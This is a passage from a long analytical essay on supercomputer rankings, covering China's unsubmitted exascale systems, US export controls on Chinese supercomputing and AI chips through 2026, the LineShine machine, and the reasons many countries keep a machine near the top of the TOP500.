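According to FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, Kahaner founded the Asian Technology Information Program, which follows Asian computing, and presented his figures at a supercomputing conference. The later figures come from The Next Platform and, for Tianhe-3, from a report reposted by TechPowerUp. A third estimate put OceanLight's peak at 2.3 exaflop/s, but it was based on 160 cabinets of processors, and the chip count in the papers fills only 105.

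Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* questioned the Linpack figures because the prize-winning simulation ran at 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision (32-bit numbers), too small a gain from shorter numbers if the machine had really reached the reported 1.05 in double precision. The objection is weak because Linpack gets much closer to a machine's peak than most scientific programs do. One of the papers Lockwood cites also gives the chip the same speed in both precisions, in which case the simulation used about 80% of the peak.

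OceanLight's peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s is well supported, because anyone can recalculate it from the published hardware specifications. Its Linpack score comes from secondhand reports but is plausible. TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on Linpack, and the same share would give OceanLight about 1.1 exaflop/s.

The evidence for Tianhe-3 is much thinner. Reports disagree about which processors it uses and whether it is in Tianjin or Guangzhou. It probably exists and performs at roughly exascale, but nobody outside China can say with confidence which of the two machines is faster.

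### Why China never submitted them

The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (2021) gathered explanations from laboratory directors in the United States, Japan and Europe, who agreed that the decision was political but disagreed about the motive. In April 2021, a month after the reported tests, the US government restricted sales to the organisations behind both machines, so publishing their scores could have drawn attention to other suppliers. A second theory was that Beijing expected Frontier to take first place within months and did not want to hold the position only briefly. Some also suspected that China wanted to make the list less valuable by leaving it.

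Fear of further sanctions fits the evidence best. Dongarra also blamed geopolitical tension, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. The theory about Frontier explains less, because either machine could have led the June and November 2021 lists, when Fugaku was first with 0.442 exaflop/s. The short time it spent in first place in 2010 had also not discouraged China.

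The decision does not seem to have come from the engineers. The Next Platform's Chinese contact was unhappy that the world would not recognise the engineers' work, and the teams still published papers that revealed the hardware. If the government had mainly wanted to keep the technology secret, it would presumably have stopped those papers too.

### From 228 listed systems to 18

China had 228 systems on the TOP500 in November 2019, nearly twice as many as the United States. The number fell to 173 in November 2021, 104 in November 2023 and 40 in November 2025. In November 2026 China had 18, the seventh most of any country, and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

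Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting systems to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* dates the end of submissions for China's fastest systems to about 2021, while a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) gives 2023. Both could be right if China held back its largest machines first and most of the others later. The number of Chinese systems on the list fell slowly until late 2022, then dropped by about 30 on each of the next two lists.

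As in 2016, new entries push slower machines off the list even if those machines are still running. A country that submits nothing new will therefore lose places on almost every list, no matter how much it builds.

Many of China's 228 listed systems were commercial clusters, so the starting count was a poor measure of scientific computing. China's decline on the list therefore reflects two changes in what owners chose to report, and it could have happened while the country's computing capacity was growing.

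Countries compare very differently by combined speed than by number of machines. China's 18 listed systems together reached 2.36 exaflop/s in November 2026, second to the United States at 7.4 exaflop/s. LineShine supplied 93% of China's total. If OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still running and Kahaner's estimates are right, including them would double that total.

### What the race was worth

These machines produced real scientific results, but hardly any depended on being first. During the pandemic, Japanese researchers used Fugaku, before it was fully open, to simulate how droplets carrying the coronavirus spread through trains and offices. A team using Frontier won the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize for modelling the atoms in magnesium alloys. Another team used Frontier to run a global atmosphere model with cells about 3 kilometres wide, simulating more than a year of weather per day of computing.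 The Earth Simulator's global model in 2002 used 10-kilometre cells.

OceanLight won its prize for simulating in 304 seconds a task that Google's Sycamore quantum processor had done in 200 seconds. An earlier estimate was that Summit would need 10,000 years, about a billion times longer. OceanLight's theoretical peak is only about seven times Summit's, so nearly all of the improvement came from better algorithms and lower precision rather than faster hardware.

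AMD, which had little presence in supercomputer accelerators before Frontier, was the largest beneficiary in industry. By The Next Platform's count, machines with AMD accelerators supplied about 7.2 exaflop/s on the November 2025 TOP500 list, or 37.8% of the theoretical peak of all accelerated machines. Frontier and El Capitan accounted for two thirds of the AMD total. AMD also sells a close relative of the El Capitan chip, the MI300X, for AI data centres, so the government helped pay for a commercial product line.

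Intel got much less from a similar contract. Its accelerators accounted for 10.9% of the same total, and Aurora alone made up about 95% of that share. Hardly anyone else had bought them for a large listed machine, and Intel began to withdraw the chip in 2024. A large government order gave both companies a first customer, but only AMD then found many others.

Reaching exascale by a particular date probably had little military value. JASON told the Energy Department in 2013 that nuclear weapons work needed steady gains in computing but did not require an exaflop/s specifically. It foresaw no significant harm to national security if the department missed its 2020 target. El Capitan arrived in 2024, and until then the weapons laboratories continued to certify the stockpile every year on slower machines. It is not publicly known whether OceanLight or Tianhe-3 gave China's weapons designers anything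 that older Chinese machines could not.

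## Export controls on China's supercomputers and China's return to first place, 2015–2026

China built OceanLight and Tianhe-3 while the United States was tightening restrictions on what their builders could buy. The first restrictions, in 2015, applied to four Chinese institutions. By the end of 2026, American rules covered AI chips, the equipment for making them, and the computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. China nevertheless took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, which runs on a Chinese-designed processor.

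### The Intel refusal and the Matrix-2000

The 2006 export formula limited the speed of whole computers, so it did little to stop customers from buying thousands of processors and assembling the machines themselves. On 18 February 2015 the Commerce Department targeted specific customers instead, adding the military university NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and boards in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and officials believed that both machines served "nuclear explosive activities". The notice gave no evidence for this. Exporters now needed a licence to send the four institutions anything covered by American export rules, and officials would judge each application separately.

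The department also refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. NUDT had planned to replace the machine's accelerators with Intel's next model, which would have raised its theoretical peak from 55 petaflop/s to about 100. Instead it designed an accelerator of its own, the Matrix-2000. The chip has 128 cores, and each completes 16 double-precision operations per clock cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second, so

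128 × 16 × (1.2 × 10^9) = 2.46 teraflop/s

That is nearly two and a half times the speed of the Intel accelerators it replaced. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached the theoretical peak that NUDT had wanted, but it entered the TOP500 only in June 2018, about three years late. It ranked fourth, with 61.4 petaflop/s on Linpack, and still used Intel server processors that NUDT had bought before the refusal.

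China did not lose first place as a result. Sunway TaihuLight, with its Chinese processors, took over from Tianhe-2 in June 2016.

### The listings of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 the department added five more organisations to the Entity List, including the manufacturer Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The other three were chip companies with ownership ties to Sugon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identifies Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale work. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers, and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's general staff.

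This time officials adopted a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse a licence. They also updated NUDT's entry because the university had been buying goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, and using four unlisted addresses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more Chinese organisations to the Entity List in April 2021. Four were national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three were chip designers, including Phytium, which supplied processors for Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven, that they had bought American goods for activities that supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction. It does not specify what the Shenzhen centre had done.

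The Shenzhen entry lists "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as another name for the centre, and TOP500 credits an organisation of that name with building LineShine. The United States had therefore restricted sales to LineShine's builder for five years before the machine took first place.

### The October 2022 rule

Many supercomputer parts depend on American technology but are made in other countries, and ordinary export controls did not reach them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended licence requirements to certain foreign-made goods. The requirement applied if American software or technology had gone into a product, or into the main equipment of the factory that made it. It covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including Sugon, Phytium, NUDT and the Shenzhen centre. A Taiwanese factory using American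 equipment could no longer make chips designed by these organisations without a licence.

The rule also restricted sales for any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in double precision, or 200 petaflop/s in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Equipment two metres high would fill that volume on roughly 600 square metres of floor, about the footprint of TaihuLight.

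The volume limit presumably separates one tightly connected machine from equipment spread across many buildings. It also makes the definition stricter as chips improve, because more speed fits into the same space. One LineShine cabinet has a peak of about 31 petaflop/s, so four of its roughly 90 cabinets would together count as a supercomputer.

The new threshold was 40,000 times the 2006 limit for machines without vector processors, but the 2022 rule also covered parts. Sellers needed a licence for a wide range of parts if they knew the parts would be used to build or maintain a machine above the threshold in China, and officials would normally refuse it. On paper, this stopped customers from assembling a machine themselves, but enforcement still depended on what sellers knew about their customers.

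Other parts of the rule required licences for the most advanced AI chips and for equipment that makes advanced chips. Officials justified the rule by citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and surveillance. They expected about 1,600 more licence applications a year from the controls on chips and the computers containing them, and five from the controls on supercomputer and chip-factory uses, so they evidently thought the chip controls would affect far more trade.

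### LineShine's processor and memory

Most of what outsiders know about LineShine comes from Dongarra, who reports that hardware development began in 2023, after all of these measures. LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, previously worked at NUDT.

Each of LineShine's processors, called the LX2, has 304 cores in eight clusters of 38. At 1.55 billion cycles a second, the chip has a double-precision peak of 60.3 teraflop/s. Each core therefore completes

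(60.3 × 10^12) / (304 × 1.55 × 10^9) = 128 operations per cycle

Each LX2 core completes 128 operations per clock cycle, compared with eight for a small core in TaihuLight. Most of the difference comes from the matrix unit in each LX2 core. An ordinary vector unit multiplies two lists of eight numbers pair by pair, which yields eight products. A matrix unit can multiply every number in one list by every number in the other, which yields 64 products from the same 16 numbers. Adding each product to a running total takes another 64 operations, for a total of 128.

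AI accelerators contain similar matrix units, but LineShine's designers put them inside the general-purpose cores, so a program does not have to send work to a separate chip. The program reaches full speed only if software can turn its calculations into matrix multiplications. The designers did this for stencil calculations, common in weather and earthquake models, which update each cell using the values of its neighbours. Dongarra reports that these ran up to 4.1 times as fast as versions the compiler prepared automatically, and that the method could use more than 40% of the matrix units' capacity.

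The processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips beside the cores that deliver about 4 terabytes a second, and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory that is slower and further away. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program has to do about 15 operations for each byte it fetches from HBM, compared with 22 on TaihuLight. The whole machine has about 1.5 petabytes of HBM, far less than the 11-petabyte matrix in the Linpack run, so a dedicated circuit moves blocks of data between the two kinds of memory.

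LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, or 45,360 processors in total. Each node sends data through eight network ports with a combined speed of 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second. The network is a fat tree, a branching design with more capacity near the trunk so that distant nodes can communicate without a bottleneck.

### How well it performs

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, more than any other machine in the top five. It uses about 19 megawatts per exaflop/s, slightly more than Frontier. The processors alone would use 31 of the 42 megawatts if each drew the 690 watts that Dongarra gives for a processor running at peak speed.

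The criticism that TaihuLight was built for Linpack applies less to LineShine. On HPCG, a sparse-matrix benchmark, LineShine reaches 0.8% of its theoretical peak, compared with 0.3% for TaihuLight and 0.6% for El Capitan.

Teams using LineShine made 14 submissions related to the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, and six became finalists (three for the main prize and three for the climate prize). One climate model divides the atmosphere into cells 1 kilometre wide and simulates 1.73 years of weather per day of computing. That is faster than Frontier's run with cells three times as wide, but the comparison overstates the performance of LineShine's hardware because AI replaced some of the physics calculations and reduced the computation required by 62%.

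Another team simulated a brain with 86 billion neurons at 24.4 petaflop/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. The HPCG result was a similarly small share of peak.

### What China has not disclosed

Dongarra writes that the exact processor model, the manufacturer and the manufacturing process "are not stated", and he does not identify the supplier of the HBM. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, calls the machine fully domestic and its technologies "domestically developed". This does not settle where the parts came from, because a foreign factory can make a chip that a Chinese company developed.

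LineShine uses about a ninth of the power that TaihuLight needed for the same Linpack speed, which suggests that its chips were made with a much newer manufacturing process. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is one possible source of the chips. The research group Epoch AI reports that SMIC mass-produces chips with a 7-nanometre process that has about half the transistor density of the best process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

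Foreign sources are also possible. Investigators took apart the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, and found silicon from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both. No comparable evidence about the LX2 is public.

Some of the figures in Dongarra's report conflict:

| Detail | Figures given | More likely figure |
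|---|---|---|
| HBM per processor | 32 and 64 gigabytes | 32, which matches the total of about 1.5 petabytes |
| Pieces of silicon that do the computing, per processor | One and two | Unclear |
| HPCG score | 22.00 and 21.02 petaflop/s | 22.00, the score on the official list |
| Cores in the whole machine | 13,698,720, but 22,680 nodes of 608 cores make 13,789,440 | 13,789,440, the number on the official list |

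None of these discrepancies casts doubt on the Linpack score, because the number of nodes, the processor's speed and the theoretical peak are consistent with one another.

### Did the controls fail?

LineShine is strong evidence that the controls failed to keep China from building a leading supercomputer. An organisation on the Entity List began the project after the strictest rules took effect, and its machine is first in the world on both Linpack and HPCG. If a Chinese factory made the LX2 and its memory, China no longer needs foreign suppliers for a machine of this size. If some parts came from abroad, sellers evaded the controls or the builder used old stock. Either way, China has the kind of machine that officials wanted to deny its weapons designers. The October 2022 rule's stated aim was only to "limit" China's access to such computing.

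The controls probably also delayed particular machines. Tianhe-2A arrived about three years late. Sugon had planned a two-exaflop/s machine for Shenzhen in 2022, and LineShine, which is about that fast, appeared in the same city four years later. LineShine's energy efficiency is also close to that of an American machine from 2022. These cases suggest a delay of three or four years, but the controls may not account for all of it, since Argonne's Aurora faced no sanctions and still reached exascale six years after its original delivery date.

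The delay did not affect China's best machines. TaihuLight led the list while NUDT was still waiting for its accelerators, and OceanLight reportedly reached exascale before Frontier.

This history gives mixed support to the view that the controls sped up Chinese chip design. The clearest supporting example is NUDT, which bought 80,000 Intel chips for Tianhe-2 and then designed its own accelerator when it could not buy more. But the Sunway group had put a Chinese processor in a supercomputer in 2011, four years before the refusal, and TaihuLight's chip was well under way by 2015. Japan designed the processors for its K computer and Fugaku without being under an embargo. Sugon is a counterexample, since its exascale plan relied on a processor derived from AMD's designs and stalled after the 2019 listing.

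The controls probably made NUDT design an accelerator sooner than it would have otherwise, while setting Sugon back. China's government already wanted domestic processors and was paying for them before 2015, so the controls were only part of the reason China developed them.

### From supercomputers to AI chips and rented computing

Since 2022 the American government has paid more attention to AI chips than to individual supercomputers. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high speed with a fast link to other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls and dropped link speed from the test for chips.

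In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December President Trump loosened the policy towards China, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls again and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, says the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that were already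 serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Because officials fear that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass advanced chips on to China, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it issued the rule because customers could get around limits on shipping chips by renting the same chips in a third country.

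The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two sites. The limit is a tiny fraction of the number of chips in the largest AI data centres, which suggests that officials want to restrict China's total supply of computing, not just its access to a few giant machines.

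### The argument from volume

Export controls can limit how much AI computing a country has even if they fail to stop it from building a single supercomputer. LineShine needed 45,360 processors. A government that wants one flagship machine can accept high costs, slow deliveries and a factory that discards most of the processors it makes. If each silicon wafer yielded only ten good processors, LineShine would require about 4,500 wafers, whereas a million processors would require 100,000.

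Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of this argument. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the computers inside could use, and used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

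Of the other Chinese sites the researchers examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The table compares the two sites with LineShine. The chip count for Colossus 2 is a rough calculation, assuming all the chips are Nvidia B200s or B300s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

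| | LineShine | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | 45,360 | About 113,000 | About 450,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 | About 2.2 × 10^21 |
| Relative to Colossus 2 | 2% | 7% | 100% |

The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 thus has about a quarter of the AI capacity of Horinger, a Chinese data centre that is far behind the leader. Horinger is growing, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

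Huawei's total output is probably a better guide to China's computing power than any single site. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rounds this gap to 25 times. A data centre containing every AI chip Huawei makes in 2026 would still be smaller than Colossus 2.

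Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Chinese manufacturers to supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, at 96 gigabytes each. Another 510,000 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and the remaining 750,000 use slower memory. LineShine's HBM amounts to about 6% of what Chinese manufacturers are expected to supply for the 950DT that year, so a shortage that severely limits Huawei would hardly affect a single supercomputer.

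Chinese demand for Huawei's AI chips also exceeds what the company can make. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had therefore put off selling them abroad.

These comparisons use theoretical speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider. But China also has other chip designers and American chips that it bought earlier. Some estimates overstate the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, the same increase would give Huawei nearly four times Nvidia's output for 2026.

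The larger weakness of the argument is that Chinese companies do not have to rely on Chinese chips. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the shipment would provide as much computing capacity as three million H100s, more than three times that of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. China's shortage of AI computing therefore depends on whether Washington keeps restricting chip sales and rentals, although LineShine shows that China's supply of leading supercomputers no longer depends on those restrictions.

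## Why many nations keep a machine near the top

The TOP500 came out 68 times between June 1993 and November 2026. Machines in the United States led 38 of those lists, those in Japan 17 and those in China 13. The lead passed from one country to another 14 times, including four times in the first four years. The United States had the longest unbroken run, leading 12 lists from November 2004 to June 2010. Twenty-two machines have been first (12 American, six Japanese and four Chinese), and none was in Europe.

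The two exascale machines that China never submitted could change this tally. If Tianhe-3 scored 1.3 exaflop/s, as David Kahaner estimated, it would have led the seven lists from June 2021 to June 2024. The totals would then be 33 lists for the United States, 20 for China and 15 for Japan. The evidence for Tianhe-3 is thin, but even without it, OceanLight would have led two of the 17 lists that Japan led.

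### How many countries are near the frontier

The table shows the number of countries with a listed machine above each of several thresholds. The last column shows the number with a machine at least as fast as the world's fastest three years earlier.

| List | One tenth of the top score, petaflop/s | Countries at one half | At one tenth | At one twentieth | At the record of three years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
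| November 2002 | 0.0036 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| June 2011 | 0.82 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| November 2022 | 110 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| November 2026 | 220 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

In TOP500's *November 2002* (2002), Japan, the United States and France each have a near-frontier machine. Britain and Germany also qualify if the threshold is lowered to one twentieth of the top machine's performance.

By June 2011 China had joined the group. R&D World (2011) counted ten petascale machines on that month's list: five in the United States, two each in Japan and China, and one in France. Germany's fastest machine fell short of a petaflop/s, but its score was about 1% above one tenth of the K computer's. Russia also qualifies if the threshold is lowered to one twentieth of the K computer's score.

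In November 2022, the United States, Japan, Finland and Italy were the only four countries with a listed supercomputer at least one tenth as fast as the top machine. China met only the one-twentieth threshold, with the ageing TaihuLight. The true count at one tenth was probably five, because China is known to have several exascale-class systems that it does not submit to the list, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

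Seven countries were above the threshold on the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026): China, the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and Finland. South Korea became the eighth in November with a new machine, HANGANG, at 342.6 petaflop/s. Britain's Isambard-AI, at 216.5 petaflop/s, falls 1.5% short. Lowering the threshold to one twentieth would add Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Saudi Arabia.

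No other newcomer affects these counts. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the number of machines above 100 petaflop/s rose from 25 to 27 between the two lists. The second addition was Lux, an American machine.

The number of nations with a machine at least one tenth as fast as the leader can change a great deal without anyone switching off a machine. When Japan finished the K computer in November 2011, the threshold rose to 1.051 petaflop/s. France's Tera 100 just missed it at 1.050, Germany also dropped out, and the count fell from five to three. If the AI data centre Colossus had entered the 2026 list with the 7.8 exaflop/s estimated earlier, only China, the United States and Germany would have met the threshold.

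The rise to eight is also partly due to slower progress at the top. A machine exactly on the line was about two years behind in November 2002, when it would have led any list before November 2000, but more than six years behind in November 2026, when it would have led any list before June 2020. The count based on a fixed delay of three years, shown in the last column, has fallen to two. Germany's JUPITER, at 1.000 exaflop/s, is slower than Frontier was in late 2023.

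There have been several states near the top if a tenth of the leader's speed counts as near, but only one or two if the threshold is half.

### A price that one ministry can pay

The simplest reason so many countries take part is that a leading supercomputer costs little relative to a national budget. The table compares the cost of six machines with the host country's GDP in the year each joined the list.

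| Machine | Approximate cost | Host country's GDP | Cost per 100,000 of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, Japan, 2002 | $500 million | $4.2 trillion | $12 |
| K computer, Japan, 2011 | $1.4 billion | $6.2 trillion | $23 |
| Tianhe-2, China, 2013 | $390 million | $9.6 trillion | $4 |
| Fugaku, Japan, 2020 | $1.2 billion | $5.1 trillion | $24 |
| Frontier, United States, 2022 | $600 million | $26 trillion | $2 |
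| JUPITER, Germany, 2025 | €500 million | €4.5 trillion | €11 |

Even the most expensive of these cost about 0.02% of one year's GDP, and governments spread the payments over several years. The US Energy Department's contracts for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan came to about $1.7 billion. Averaged over the six years from 2019 to 2024, that is less than $300 million a year, or under 1% of the department's budget. The largest AI data centres, by contrast, cost tens of billions of dollars.

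Relative to GDP, Japan paid about ten times as much for Fugaku as the United States did for Frontier. Japan's economy is smaller, and its figure includes the cost of developing a new processor. A country that uses someone else's chips can avoid most of that expense.

### Machines from a catalogue

Most countries accept foreign chips. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells the Cray EX254n, built around Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and an accelerator in one package. HANGANG, Isambard-AI, Switzerland's Alps, Saudi Arabia's Shaheen III and Greece's DAEDALUS are all EX254n machines. ExxonMobil has one in Texas, and Los Alamos National Laboratory has another for its weapons work. Their ranks differ mainly because the customers bought different numbers of units.

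Buyers abroad can also get the designs of the top American supercomputers. Finland's LUMI and HPC6, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, use the same HPE model and AMD accelerators as Frontier. Eni's newer HPC7 has the same design as El Capitan and reaches 32% of its score. HPC7 joined the list 19 months after El Capitan took first place.

India shows how much easier it has become to buy a supercomputer. In the 1980s the US government refused to sell India a two-processor Cray. In June 2026 a cloud company in Mumbai had the world's 32nd fastest machine, an 84 petaflop/s system built from Nvidia H100 chips.

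Access to advanced chips still depends on American policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted 18 close allies from most of its limits on these chips, but not Switzerland, which had one of the world's ten fastest computers. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but for four months Switzerland had reason to wonder how it would buy a successor to that machine.

### Work that does not require first place

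Governments buy these machines for work they need done whichever country leads the list. Parallel.ru's *Список 500 самых мощных компьютеров мира* (2002) reproduces the November 2002 list, in which eight of the 25 fastest machines were at organisations that design nuclear weapons, in the United States, France and Britain. Another seven, including the Earth Simulator, were at weather or climate centres.

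Nuclear powers always need fast computers for stockpile stewardship, the task of maintaining warheads without testing them, but they don't need the fastest. In 2002 Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment used a machine that scored 5% as high as the Earth Simulator. In June 2026 the French atomic energy commission's best machine scored 4% as high as LineShine.

Weather centres sometimes buy computers in ways that lower their rank. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then based in England, had two identical machines in 2002, each scoring 2.56 teraflop/s. A single machine of twice the size would have scored about 5 teraflop/s and put Britain near the frontier. But forecasts have to be ready on time, and a centre with two machines can keep working when one breaks down.

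These missions explain why a country buys a new supercomputer every few years. They explain the machine's size less well, because scientists can nearly always use more computing than the budget allows.

### Prestige and industrial policy

Prestige probably affects how large a supercomputer a country buys, and when, more than whether it buys one at all. Japan planned the K computer to regain first place, and in 2009 the government preserved most of the project's budget after scientists protested against a proposed cut.

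China's behaviour since 2021 is the best evidence that prestige is not the main motive. It apparently built two machines that could have taken first place, but submitted neither for ranking. Fear of sanctions may have outweighed the desire for publicity, but China evidently wanted the machines even when it could not publicise them. A wish to be first also cannot explain Finland's LUMI or South Korea's HANGANG, since neither had any prospect of taking first place, although either government may have enjoyed a high rank in its own region.

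Industrial policy has a clearer record. Through its orders for Frontier and El Capitan, the US Energy Department paid HPE and AMD to develop designs that they then sold in Finland and Italy. By June 2026, according to TOP500, HPE had supplied six of the ten fastest machines, and AMD's chips accounted for more than 40% of the top ten's combined score.

China is now using large machines to build demand for Chinese chips. Its only new entry on the November 2026 list was a China Telecom cloud system with accelerators from MetaX and processors from Hygon, whose designs derive from AMD's. Hygon's chips had last entered the list in 2018, the year before the United States sanctioned the company. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the LineShine team has adapted more than 220 programs to its machine. Those programs give the designers of the machine's Chinese processor a reason to make a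 successor.

Such a policy can easily fail. Intel gained almost no other large customers from its work on Aurora, and many of Japan's vector machines went to domestic buyers.

### Sharing the bill in Europe

Small countries find a flagship machine much harder to afford. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a comparison that an AI model compiled from public figures, gives Finland 0.27% of world GDP and Germany 4.32%. A machine at JUPITER's price would therefore take 16 times as large a share of GDP in Finland as in Germany.

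Finland nevertheless hosts LUMI, because the EuroHPC fund and a consortium of ten countries paid for it. In the same comparison, Finland had 2.6% of the TOP500's combined speed in November 2025, nearly ten times its share of world GDP. Britain and France each had a smaller share of the speed than of GDP. These ratios are based on where the machines are located, although researchers in the other nine countries also use LUMI.

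EuroHPC has also brought new countries into the upper part of the list. Greece had no machine on the list for ten years until DAEDALUS, which EuroHPC helped buy, entered in 31st place in June 2026.

Without EuroHPC's purchases, Germany and Finland would not be near the frontier, though Italy would still qualify through Eni's machine. If each government or group of governments that pays for its own machines is counted once, the European Union's three hosts count as one, and the 2026 total falls from eight to six.

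### Why the contest keeps reopening

A supercomputer loses its value quickly, so a country that falls behind gets another chance to catch up within a few years. On average, a machine that reaches first place has held it for about a year and a half. Summit, which took first place in 2018, was out of service by the end of 2024.

Electricity is one reason that owners replace machines that still work. TaihuLight draws 15.4 megawatts for 93 petaflop/s, while Alps draws 7.1 megawatts for 435. Hardware like that of Alps could match TaihuLight's speed with

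7.1 × (93 / 435) = 1.5 megawatts

Dongarra estimated that the Earth Simulator's power cost $6 million a year for about 7 megawatts. At that rate, the change would save roughly $12 million a year, which the owner could put towards a new machine.

A laboratory can also change suppliers each time it replaces a machine. Oak Ridge's Summit had IBM processors and Nvidia accelerators, but the laboratory could buy both from AMD for Frontier because it was buying a whole new machine. A country buying its first supercomputer can likewise get the same generation of chips as everyone else. The previous leader keeps its software and experienced staff, but little of its hardware carries over to the next machine.

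Turnover on the TOP500 list has slowed sharply, however. *TOP500新增28套超算*, a post on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, counts 133 new systems in June 2018. Xinhua reports an official figure of 27 for November 2026, the lowest in the list's history. The machines that dropped off had spent an average of 5.4 years on the list.

Slower turnover helps countries that already have a fast machine. Six years after its debut, the Earth Simulator's original score was 3% of the leader's. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, still has 20% of the leader's score, so Japan remains near the frontier. Slower turnover also makes an outsider less likely to overtake the leaders with a single purchase.

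### Three countries design the processors

The main objection to treating this record as evidence of widely shared capability is that most host countries cannot make the chips. In November 2002, June 2011 and November 2022, companies in just two countries, the United States and Japan, designed the main processors of every near-frontier machine. In 2026 the number of countries designing them rose to three because of LineShine. Across the same lists, the number of host countries ranged from three to eight.

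Systems lower on the list depend just as heavily on American companies. TOP500 (2003) reported that the United States produced 92% of the 500 listed systems. In November 2026, according to 东方财富网, Intel supplied the processors for 50% of systems, AMD for 40% and Nvidia for 6%. The two sets of figures do not show a trend, because the older one counts whole machines and the newer one counts processors, but the American share exceeds 90% in both.

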